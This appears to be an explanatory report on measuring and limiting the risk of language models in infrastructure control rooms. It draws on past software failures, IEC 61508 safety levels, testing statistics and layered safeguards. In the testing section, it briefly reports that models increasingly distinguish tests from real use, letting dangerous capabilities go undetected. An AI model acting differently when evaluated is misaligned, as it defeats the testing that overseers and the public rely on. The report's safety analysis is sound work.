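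Later work has tried to improve the estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues replace exact probabilities with broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and have assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each factor separately, discuss their answers, and then estimate again with a confidence range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the harm attackers do without AI, then the harm they do with it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks analyses from level 1, which only identifies the worst case, to level 5, which presents a family of risk curves much like Kaplan and Garrick's.

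Attempts to measure AI risk this way have had uneven results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI adds to cybercrime by multiplying attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. Its baseline for damage without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes and success rates as their own illustrative values, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method. Both papers are mainly about catastrophic misuse. Ordinary control-room errors have received less attention, although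 they should be easier to estimate because they are more frequent and nobody is trying to cause them.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

Kaplan and Garrick told people who said they lacked the data for probabilities that, with too little data, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". A utility that installs a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a figure. Writing one down lets other people see which assumption that judgment depends on.

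A very rough figure can be enough to compare risks. Suppose the control room's error rate, the share of errors that get past the checks and the average harm could each be three times higher or lower than assumed. The expected loss could then be anywhere from about $15,000 to $11 million a year. That range is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but even its low end is well above the $4,000 a year that a retailer would lose by using the same model for 20,000 pieces of marketing copy. The utility can also use the range to decide what to measure next. It could plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the engineers catch, which would narrow the second factor within weeks.

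The better objection to rough numbers is that companies can choose the ones that suit them. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the probability depends on which event is considered. In the control room, the chance that any given instruction is both wrong and uncaught is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one such instruction in a year is about 18%. Both figures describe the same system, and a company that wants lighter rules will prefer the lower one. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn of it wherever the law lets providers and deployers choose how to measure risk.

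Fixing the period in advance would remove that choice. *CENTRY* (2026) does this by defining AI risk as the expected harm over a specified time horizon, and then limits how much each component of a system may contribute. Companies could still understate the error rate or the harm. But a regulator who has the separate factors, rather than just a rating of "low", can challenge them one at a time, for instance by asking for the test behind the claim that engineers catch 99 errors in 100.

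## What do past software failures in infrastructure show?

Small software defects have contributed to large infrastructure failures. In most of the best-documented cases, the defect had been in the system for months or years without causing harm until something around it changed. This supports the view that a component's danger depends on where and how people use it. But these cases are poor evidence of how often small defects lead to disaster, because investigators seldom write reports on defects that did no damage.

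### The 2003 blackout and lost awareness

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. A failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, contributed to the blackout.

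FirstEnergy's alarm software alerted control room staff when equipment failed or went outside its limits. At 14:14 it stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 14:41 and transferred its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The control room staff received no alert that the alarms had stopped. FirstEnergy's computer support team received automatic pages about the servers but did not warn the control room. The team restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed that it had fixed the problem, but it did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

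Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its rated load. AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a fault on one of these lines. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and concluded that there was no problem. Power from the lost lines moved onto smaller ones and overloaded them. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line shut down, and the failure spread across the region.

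FirstEnergy lacked an obvious safeguard, an alert to tell staff that the alarm system had failed. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the blackout, which eventually affected 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. FirstEnergy's staff did not try this because, for most of the afternoon, they did not know they needed to.

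Engineers needed about eight weeks to find the bug. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes it as a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. In this case, two processes could write to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds.

The software failure does not fully explain the blackout. The Task Force named four groups of causes, including poor planning and untrimmed trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. The lines would probably have hit the trees even with working alarms, but the software failure kept staff from responding in time.

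### Knight Capital and speed

A bad software release in August 2012 cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, compared with the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah assumed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg. The new code then reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg ran again without the counter to stop it. It turned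 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Nearly all of the harm came from the speed of the trading, since the average loss was only about $115 a trade. A person making the same mistake once a minute would have made 45 bad trades in the same 45 minutes and lost roughly $5,000, probably less, because so few trades would hardly have moved prices.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. An automatic stop could have contained it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had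 not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

### The Therac-25 and missing hardware

The Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Nobody ever officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, *Medical Devices*), so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together from public documents.

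The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or aim a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Feitelson traces the overdoses to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. An operator might select X-rays by mistake and quickly correct the entry to electrons. If the software missed the correction, the machine could fire the strong beam with no target in the way.

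An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. The manufacturer left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's software contained a similar error, but its hardware blew a fuse and the patient was not harmed. Because much the same error killed people on the Therac-25, this is the closest of these cases to a controlled comparison.

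The harm from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, grew because people were slow to believe that the machine was at fault. Hospitals had only 11 of them, so neither speed nor wide distribution explains the harm. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its Therac-25 modified in September 1985. Leveson and Turner report that a woman treated there that December developed a striped reddening of the skin and went on receiving treatment. Nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after later accidents. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the hardware backups that engineers still use.

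### CrowdStrike, AWS and shared software

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 failure to a feature added that February. The feature expected 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every update allowed any value for the 21st input, so the software never checked it. On July 19, an update required a specific value for that input, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed.

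CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but its 12 automated test cases also accepted any value for the 21st input. The program that validated updates assumed that all 21 inputs would arrive, so it approved the faulty update. The company then released the update without a staged rollout, in which a few computers receive a change first. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. If CrowdStrike had updated 1% of them first and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 would have crashed. Because the software loads early in start-up, many machines crashed again at every restart, and staff had to repair them by hand.

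*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reported downtime at internet addresses belonging to 759 US hospitals. Over half of the nearly 1,100 disrupted services were non-clinical or could not be categorised, so the number of hospitals affected is a poor measure of harm to patients.

The October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also began with a hidden defect, this time in automation that maintains DNS records, the internet's address book. The blogger mohitmishra786 explains in *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US-EAST-1 Internal DNS Resolution Failure* that a race condition left the address record for a widely used database empty, so other programs could not find it. InfoQ (2025) reported that the failure affected most AWS services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. A rule against publishing an empty record would probably have prevented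 the outage.

Correcting the record did not end the disruption, because other services that depended on the database had developed problems of their own. According to the timeline in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database's errors lasted just under three hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages between November 11 and 17, 2026, hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the FAA's network fault halted flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. The government and the companies reported no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.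 Microsoft partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Without inquiry reports, these outages add little to what the older cases show.

The reported connection with AI is indirect. AI tools have helped to find serious flaws in common software such as PHP, a language that runs many websites, and organisations have rushed to install the fixes. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to that patching. The agency said only that the network had gone offline during routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the outage shows that patching quickly can cause failures, but patching slowly is also risky. A staged rollout would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer. Google has reported that attackers use language models to work backwards from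 a patch to the flaw it repairs. Rushed or delayed patching can harm an organisation that doesn't use AI, so the outages are not precedents for errors by a model in a control room.

### How the harm grew

| Failure | Defect | Main amplifier | Harm | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | Race condition in alarm software | Staff unaware of failing lines | 61,800 megawatts of demand affected | Alarm for the alarm system |
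| Knight Capital | Old code on one of eight servers | Speed | Over $460 million | Second check; automatic stop |
| Therac-25 | Race conditions in reading input | Hardware safeguards left out | Six known overdoses, some fatal | Independent interlock |
| CrowdStrike | 21 inputs expected, 20 supplied | Same update sent everywhere at once | 8.5 million computers | Staged rollout |
| AWS | Race condition in address records | Many services relying on one database | 14.5 hours of disruption | Check for empty records |

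Each defect was tiny compared with the harm it caused, but its size explains very little. Power Peg's missing counter caused no harm for seven years, until a reused flag and a server missed during deployment activated the code. CrowdStrike's mismatch was already present in February, five months before it caused the July outage. Measuring the quality of the old code would not have revealed the increased risk in either case. Similarly, a capability test cannot detect that a model has been moved from copywriting to grid switching.

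Lost awareness was the main amplifier in the blackout and a lesser one in two of the other failures. FirstEnergy's staff had phone calls, Knight's had emails and the hospital in Yakima had a patient with visible injuries, but in each case people did not recognise the warning. A barrier that works without anyone understanding the problem, such as the Therac-20's interlocks, would therefore have been a more reliable remedy than more warnings.

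These five cases are famous because they went badly. GE Energy, which made FirstEnergy's alarm software, had supplied the same system to more than 100 utilities, and The Register reported that the bug had not appeared at any other. A study for the Task Force found that FirstEnergy's tree-trimming was in line with common industry practice, so other utilities presumably ran similar risks without a blackout. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data on a live market. The SEC described that episode only because of the much larger loss that followed.

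If 10,000 small software defects exist and five cause disasters, the chance that any one defect causes a disaster is 1 in 2,000. Anyone who reads only the five inquiry reports will find that a small defect led to disaster every time. Inquiries also make missing barriers look more decisive than they are, because nobody counts the companies that lack the same barrier and have had no accident.

A long record without failures can make software seem safer than it is. GE said that its software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By a standard statistical rule, that record is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one failure per million hours. A hundred utilities running the software around the clock would log 876,000 hours a year, so the industry could still have expected almost one failure a year.

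### How far the comparison with language models holds

The lessons from these cases about the systems and practices around software apply to language models with little change. An agent that can place orders or change settings can repeat a mistake as fast as Knight's server did. A developer that replaces a cloud model for every customer on the same day takes the same risk CrowdStrike took. Using one language model to check another is similar to CrowdStrike's use of a validator. If both models rely on the same out-of-date manual, the second will approve the first one's error.

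A language model's errors would be harder to investigate. GE's engineers reproduced the alarm failure in a laboratory by slowing the system down and feeding it alarms. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a question that produced a wrong answer in the control room may produce a right one in the laboratory. Investigators would need the exact input, settings and model version, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. Randomness also has a benefit, because an occasional error is unlikely to occur at every site at once, whereas CrowdStrike's update crashed computers in the same way everywhere. This benefit largely disappears when something in the question misleads the model, since it may then give the wrong answer nearly every time.

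An error in a general-purpose model cannot be fixed by correcting a line of code. GE sent its customers a patch, and CrowdStrike could state that its particular failure can no longer recur. A developer that retrains a model can show that an error has become rarer but can seldom show that it has gone. Ordinary software can also fail without a coding error, which narrows the difference. Leveson and Turner wrote that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors at all, and that most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left out or mishandled some situation. The code in those accidents did what its designers had asked. General-purpose models have the same weakness on a larger scale, because nobody can specify the right response to every question that staff might ask.

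A language model might even have helped in some of these cases. It could have read Knight's 97 emails as they arrived, or collected the reports that FirstEnergy's operators received separately and rarely shared with one another.

The most worrying difference is that a model's errors can look like correct answers. CrowdStrike's customers could see that their computers had crashed. The nearest precedent for a plausible error is in FirstEnergy's control room, where the chart recorders kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. As far as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force could tell, nobody noticed. But AEP had its own instruments at the other end of one of the lines and could tell FirstEnergy that its data were wrong. Staff who act on a language model's advice will have that protection only if somebody checks the advice against a separate source.

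## How do language models' error rates compare with safety engineering targets?

Language models make mistakes far more often than safety engineers allow in the equipment that protects people from industrial accidents. For example, a model that answers ten questions an hour and gets 1% of them wrong makes 0.1 errors an hour. The most lenient grade in IEC 61508, the main international standard for such equipment, allows at most 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is 10,000 times lower. But the first figure counts all errors and the second counts only dangerous failures, and people would also do badly in this comparison.

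### The grades in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. It applies to safety functions, which are specific jobs such as closing a tank's feed valve if the pressure in the tank passes its limit. A sensor, a small computer and a valve might do that job together.

Suppose the pressure would pass its limit once every ten years, and the company requires tank bursts to be rarer than once in 1,000 years. The safety function must then fail less than once in 100 demands. That puts it in the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs).

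If a plant needs the function no more than once a year, the standard defines each SIL by the probability that the function fails on demand. If the plant needs it more often or continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | At the hourly ceiling, one failure every |
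|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

The two measures agree because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. If a plant needs a function once a year and the function fails one time in ten, it fails about 0.00001 times an hour on average.

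Ordinary safety equipment meets these targets. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop whose controller has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. The input module adds 1 × 10⁻⁹ and the output module another 2 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 5 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in about 23,000 years. That rate would fall in the SIL 4 range, but the engineers rated the equipment under a machinery standard whose highest level is SIL 3.

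### Why the comparison is imperfect

The safety integrity level (SIL) that a model's error rate corresponds to depends on how often people use the model. If a plant consulted the 1% model only once a year, the model would fail on 1% of demands, which is at the better end of the SIL 1 range. If staff asked it ten questions an hour, it would fail about once every ten hours, which is 10,000 times the maximum rate for SIL 1.

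IEC 61508 also counts only dangerous failures. A pressure switch that shuts down a plant for no reason has failed safely. Engineers Ireland describes the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected. A language model fails safely when it declines to answer or produces a database query that won't run. To get under the SIL 1 ceiling at ten questions an hour, the 1% model would need all but one in 10,000 of its errors to be safe.

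The control room described earlier comes much closer. Its model drafts 20,000 switching instructions a year and gets 20 of them wrong, or 0.0023 errors an hour, which is 228 times the SIL 1 ceiling. After engineers and checking software catch 99% of the errors, the rate is 0.000023 an hour, a little over twice the ceiling. If the utility counts only city-wide outages and regional blackouts as dangerous, the rate drops to 0.0000023 an hour, which is within SIL 1. This narrower definition lowers the rate as much as a tenfold cut in the model's errors would.

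Drafting instructions is not a safety function, so none of this would qualify the assistant for a SIL or breach the standard. Separate equipment disconnects an overloaded line whatever the model has advised, and this protection can allow a less strict target for the model. The SIL table is most useful for judging a proposal to remove such protection and rely on the model instead.

Averages also hide clusters of errors. Suppose 2% of a year's questions arrive during storms, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its average error rate is 1%, but its error rate during storms is fifty times that. At ten questions an hour, it makes five errors an hour when the staff have the least time to notice them. The right answer may also change with the state of the plant. For example, "Start the pump" is a sensible command when the tank is full but a damaging one when it is empty.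 *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), on plain-language commands to industrial controllers, uses the term "state-dependent command safety". *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the person asking as another source of variation. An error rate that a developer measured with its own testers may therefore be wrong for a night shift that writes in abbreviations.

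A low failure rate is only one condition for earning a SIL. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, lists two others: the architecture, including how many faults the hardware can tolerate, and "systematic capability", which covers how engineers designed and built the function. Systematic capability is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* explains that hardware engineers measure random failures, whereas software engineers earn a SIL by using increasingly rigorous development techniques. The paper argues that these techniques aren't enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

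### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a system meets the ceiling for each SIL, the tester needs:

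| SIL | Trials without a failure (on demand) | Hours without a failure (hourly rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs nearly 60% more trials to reach the same bound. If the developer fixes the fault, the count strictly has to start again, because the repaired system is a different one. A model with a true error rate of 1% has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing the SIL 3 test, which requires 3,000 correct answers in a row.

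*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argued that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft and nuclear plants need. It gave the example of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

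Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first extrapolates from a program's improvement as programmers remove its bugs. In one real program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The second shortcut has several teams write the same program separately and combines the versions' outputs by voting. The calculation of their combined failure rate assumes that the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argued no experiment could confirm at such low failure rates.

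Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that reliability requirements for critical software often lie at or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that demonstrating the reliability is more often the problem than achieving it. A record without failures proves little about future reliability. By a simple Bayesian calculation, someone who starts with no view about the failure rate (a flat prior) and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at only 50%.

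Ashmore (2014), who worked at a UK defence laboratory, was less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where reliability can be quantified.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception: ultra-high reliability is testable in theory if a system receives inputs slowly in service but can be tested on them quickly. A system that gets one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. They thought this was of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, but language models seem to fit the exception. A control-room assistant might answer only ten questions an hour. To meet the hourly SIL 1 ceiling,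 it would have to make fewer than one dangerous error in a million answers, and showing this takes 3 million trials without a failure. A thousand copies of the model, each needing ten seconds an answer, could produce 3 million answers in under nine hours.

Marking 3 million answers at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of one engineer's working time. Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. A second language model could mark the answers much faster but might repeat the first one's errors. The on-demand figures are much more practical, since an engineer could mark the 300 answers for SIL 2 in 25 hours.

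The 3/*n* rule also assumes that test questions resemble those the model will face in use. This assumption is hard to satisfy for a language model, even when the questions are sampled fairly, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The standard statistics do not account for this ability, which a component such as a pressure switch does not have.

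### What recent models score

Most published tests of language models report the share of tasks a model gets wrong, not dangerous failures per hour. Test designers also choose hard tasks, since an easy test can't tell the best models apart. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would misread a switching procedure, but they give a sense of scale.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. A control room should much prefer the newer model, even though it would rank slightly lower on accuracy, because an engineer who gets no answer will check the manual, while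 one who gets a wrong answer may operate the wrong breaker.

OpenAI's HealthBench (May 2025) scored answers in 5,000 simulated health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote, and the company's o3 model earned 60% of the available points. A missed point may be only a missing piece of advice, so the 40% that o3 missed isn't a rate of harmful answers. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) set 537 questions like those analysts answer from company filings, and o3 got 46.8% right. Later models have probably improved on both results.

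The newest engineering figures come from OpenAI's own research staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the company's agents failed 54% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, 21% of checks on training runs, and 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in a test covering finance, hardware design and other fields, but judged it bad at software engineering. An overall score would therefore be a bad basis for choosing a model for a particular task.

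The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) required models to find context and use tools, and graders applied the standards they expect of human work. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

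METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

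A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. The exact curve varies by model, but if the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, this model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes and 99.9% of the time on tasks of about a minute and a half. For 99.99%, the task would have to take about ten seconds. The curve is not reliable at that extreme, since a model can fail a ten-second task for reasons unrelated to its length, such as misreading an abbreviation.

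Independent checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

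The horizon is much shorter when measured on real work and at a higher required success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and some may have been impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. Even so, an 80% success rate means one failure in five, twice the maximum rate of failure on demand that SIL 1 allows.

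These tests don't rule out a low error rate on a narrow job. A model that fails most complex coding tasks might look up a power line's rating correctly 999 times in 1,000. A utility would learn more about the model's accuracy on that job from 300 of the utility's own questions than from any published score.

### What the standards allow

Engineers can't simply treat a language model as one more component under IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main international guidance on the subject. As a technical report, it describes methods and sets no binding requirements. It covers three arrangements:

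- AI works inside the safety function, for instance by deciding when to close the tank's feed valve.
- AI controls the equipment, and a conventional safety function keeps it within safe limits.
- Engineers use AI to help design a safety function that contains no AI when it runs.

TR 5469 doesn't forbid the first arrangement. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can justify it. Engineers can develop the first class under existing functional safety standards. The second class needs additional methods, and for the third nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A small, fixed decision tree could fall into the first class. A large language model that makes the decision itself would probably fall into the third, because nobody can specify or inspect everything it has learned. The second arrangement is much easier to defend because the SIL claim rests on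 the conventional equipment.

The TS 22440 series, which will succeed TR 5469, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, it keeps the same scope and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The part with examples was still a draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, and that existing standards do not fully address AI. US and allied guidance is stricter than TR 5469 about language models and advises against letting them make safety decisions for operational technology.

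### People make mistakes too

An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that control rooms already depend on people, who make far more errors than a SIL permits. Safety engineers have put numbers on this for decades. HEART, a method that the British specialist J. C. Williams introduced in 1986, gives typical error probabilities for different kinds of task:

| Task | Chance of error |
|---|---|
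| Returning a system to its normal state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Routine, well-practised work done quickly | 2% |
| Fairly simple work done quickly or with little attention | 9% |
| Complex work that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 16% |

The analyst then adjusts for working conditions. A shortage of time can multiply the figure by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. For the procedure in the first row, serious time pressure would raise the chance of error from 0.3% to 3.3%. Human errors therefore also cluster, in much the same circumstances as in the storm example.

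Somebody who carries out ten such procedures an hour, without time pressure, makes 0.03 errors an hour. That is 3,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling, so a person does almost as badly on this comparison as the 1% model. Engineers in the process industries allow for human error. They commonly assume that staff will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, and install automatic protection wherever that isn't good enough.

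For drafting and advice, a model with a 1% error rate may therefore be as good as the people who now do the work. It may help most when its errors differ from theirs. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health reported on 39,849 patient visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had a language model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without one. Because the clinicians still made the decisions, the model could help without being reliable enough to replace them.

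The objection is much weaker when a company wants to use a model in place of an interlock or a pressure switch. The model would then replace a device that fails once in thousands of years and was installed because people are unreliable. Analysts also have no equivalent of HEART's table of working conditions for models. They can estimate, with wide error bars, how much worse a tired, hurried engineer will perform, but they have no standard multiplier for an out-of-date manual in the model's documents or an alarm that never appeared in its training data.

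## How can a system be designed to limit the harm from a model's error?

Engineers usually can't make a language model reliable enough for a safety function, but they can limit the harm when it is wrong. They can deny it direct control, cap the settings it may change, and install separate equipment that stops the process before anyone gets hurt. They can also require a person to approve the model's output, though this is often the least dependable safeguard. Together, these measures can keep accidents rare even if the model errs often, provided they don't all fail at once.

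The process industries estimate the combined effect with layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the rate of dangerous errors by the chance that each safeguard misses one. Suppose a model at a chemical plant makes ten dangerous errors a year. An engineer who reviews its output misses 1 in 10, and an interlock, an automatic device that blocks a dangerous action or stops the process, fails 1 time in 100:

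10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one per 100 years

Now suppose the engineer is tired, or has come to trust the model, and misses half of the errors:

10 × 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.05 accidents a year, or one per 20 years

The interlock also has to act five times a year instead of once. That is too often for IEC 61508's on-demand figures, so the second result is rougher than the first.

Multiplying is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose 1 in 100 errors comes from a faulty temperature sensor that the model, the engineer and the interlock all rely on. Nothing catches those errors, so they cause 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 accidents a year, ten times the total in the first calculation. Giving the interlock its own sensor would do far more good than buying an interlock that fails half as often.

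### Limiting what the model can do

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, use the term "bounded deployment" for deliberately restricting an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its errors can spread. They recommend it as the default for safety-critical or irreversible actions. In the risk formula, bounded deployment lowers the consequence of an error without requiring a better model.

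The simplest restriction is to let the model advise but not act. It reads data and recommends an action, which a person carries out through the ordinary controls. Neither a mistaken model nor an attacker who has taken it over can then act directly, but a person can still follow bad advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial AI advice, describes a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommends a response based on a suspect flow reading. The framework therefore grades the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, and accepts "hold", "verify" or "escalate" as a correct answer when the evidence is poor. It also distinguishes advisory systems from supervised ones, which propose corrections for approval, and from autonomous ones, which work within fixed limits. A system's authority may be reduced in an emergency,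 but it can't be increased just because the model claims to need more.

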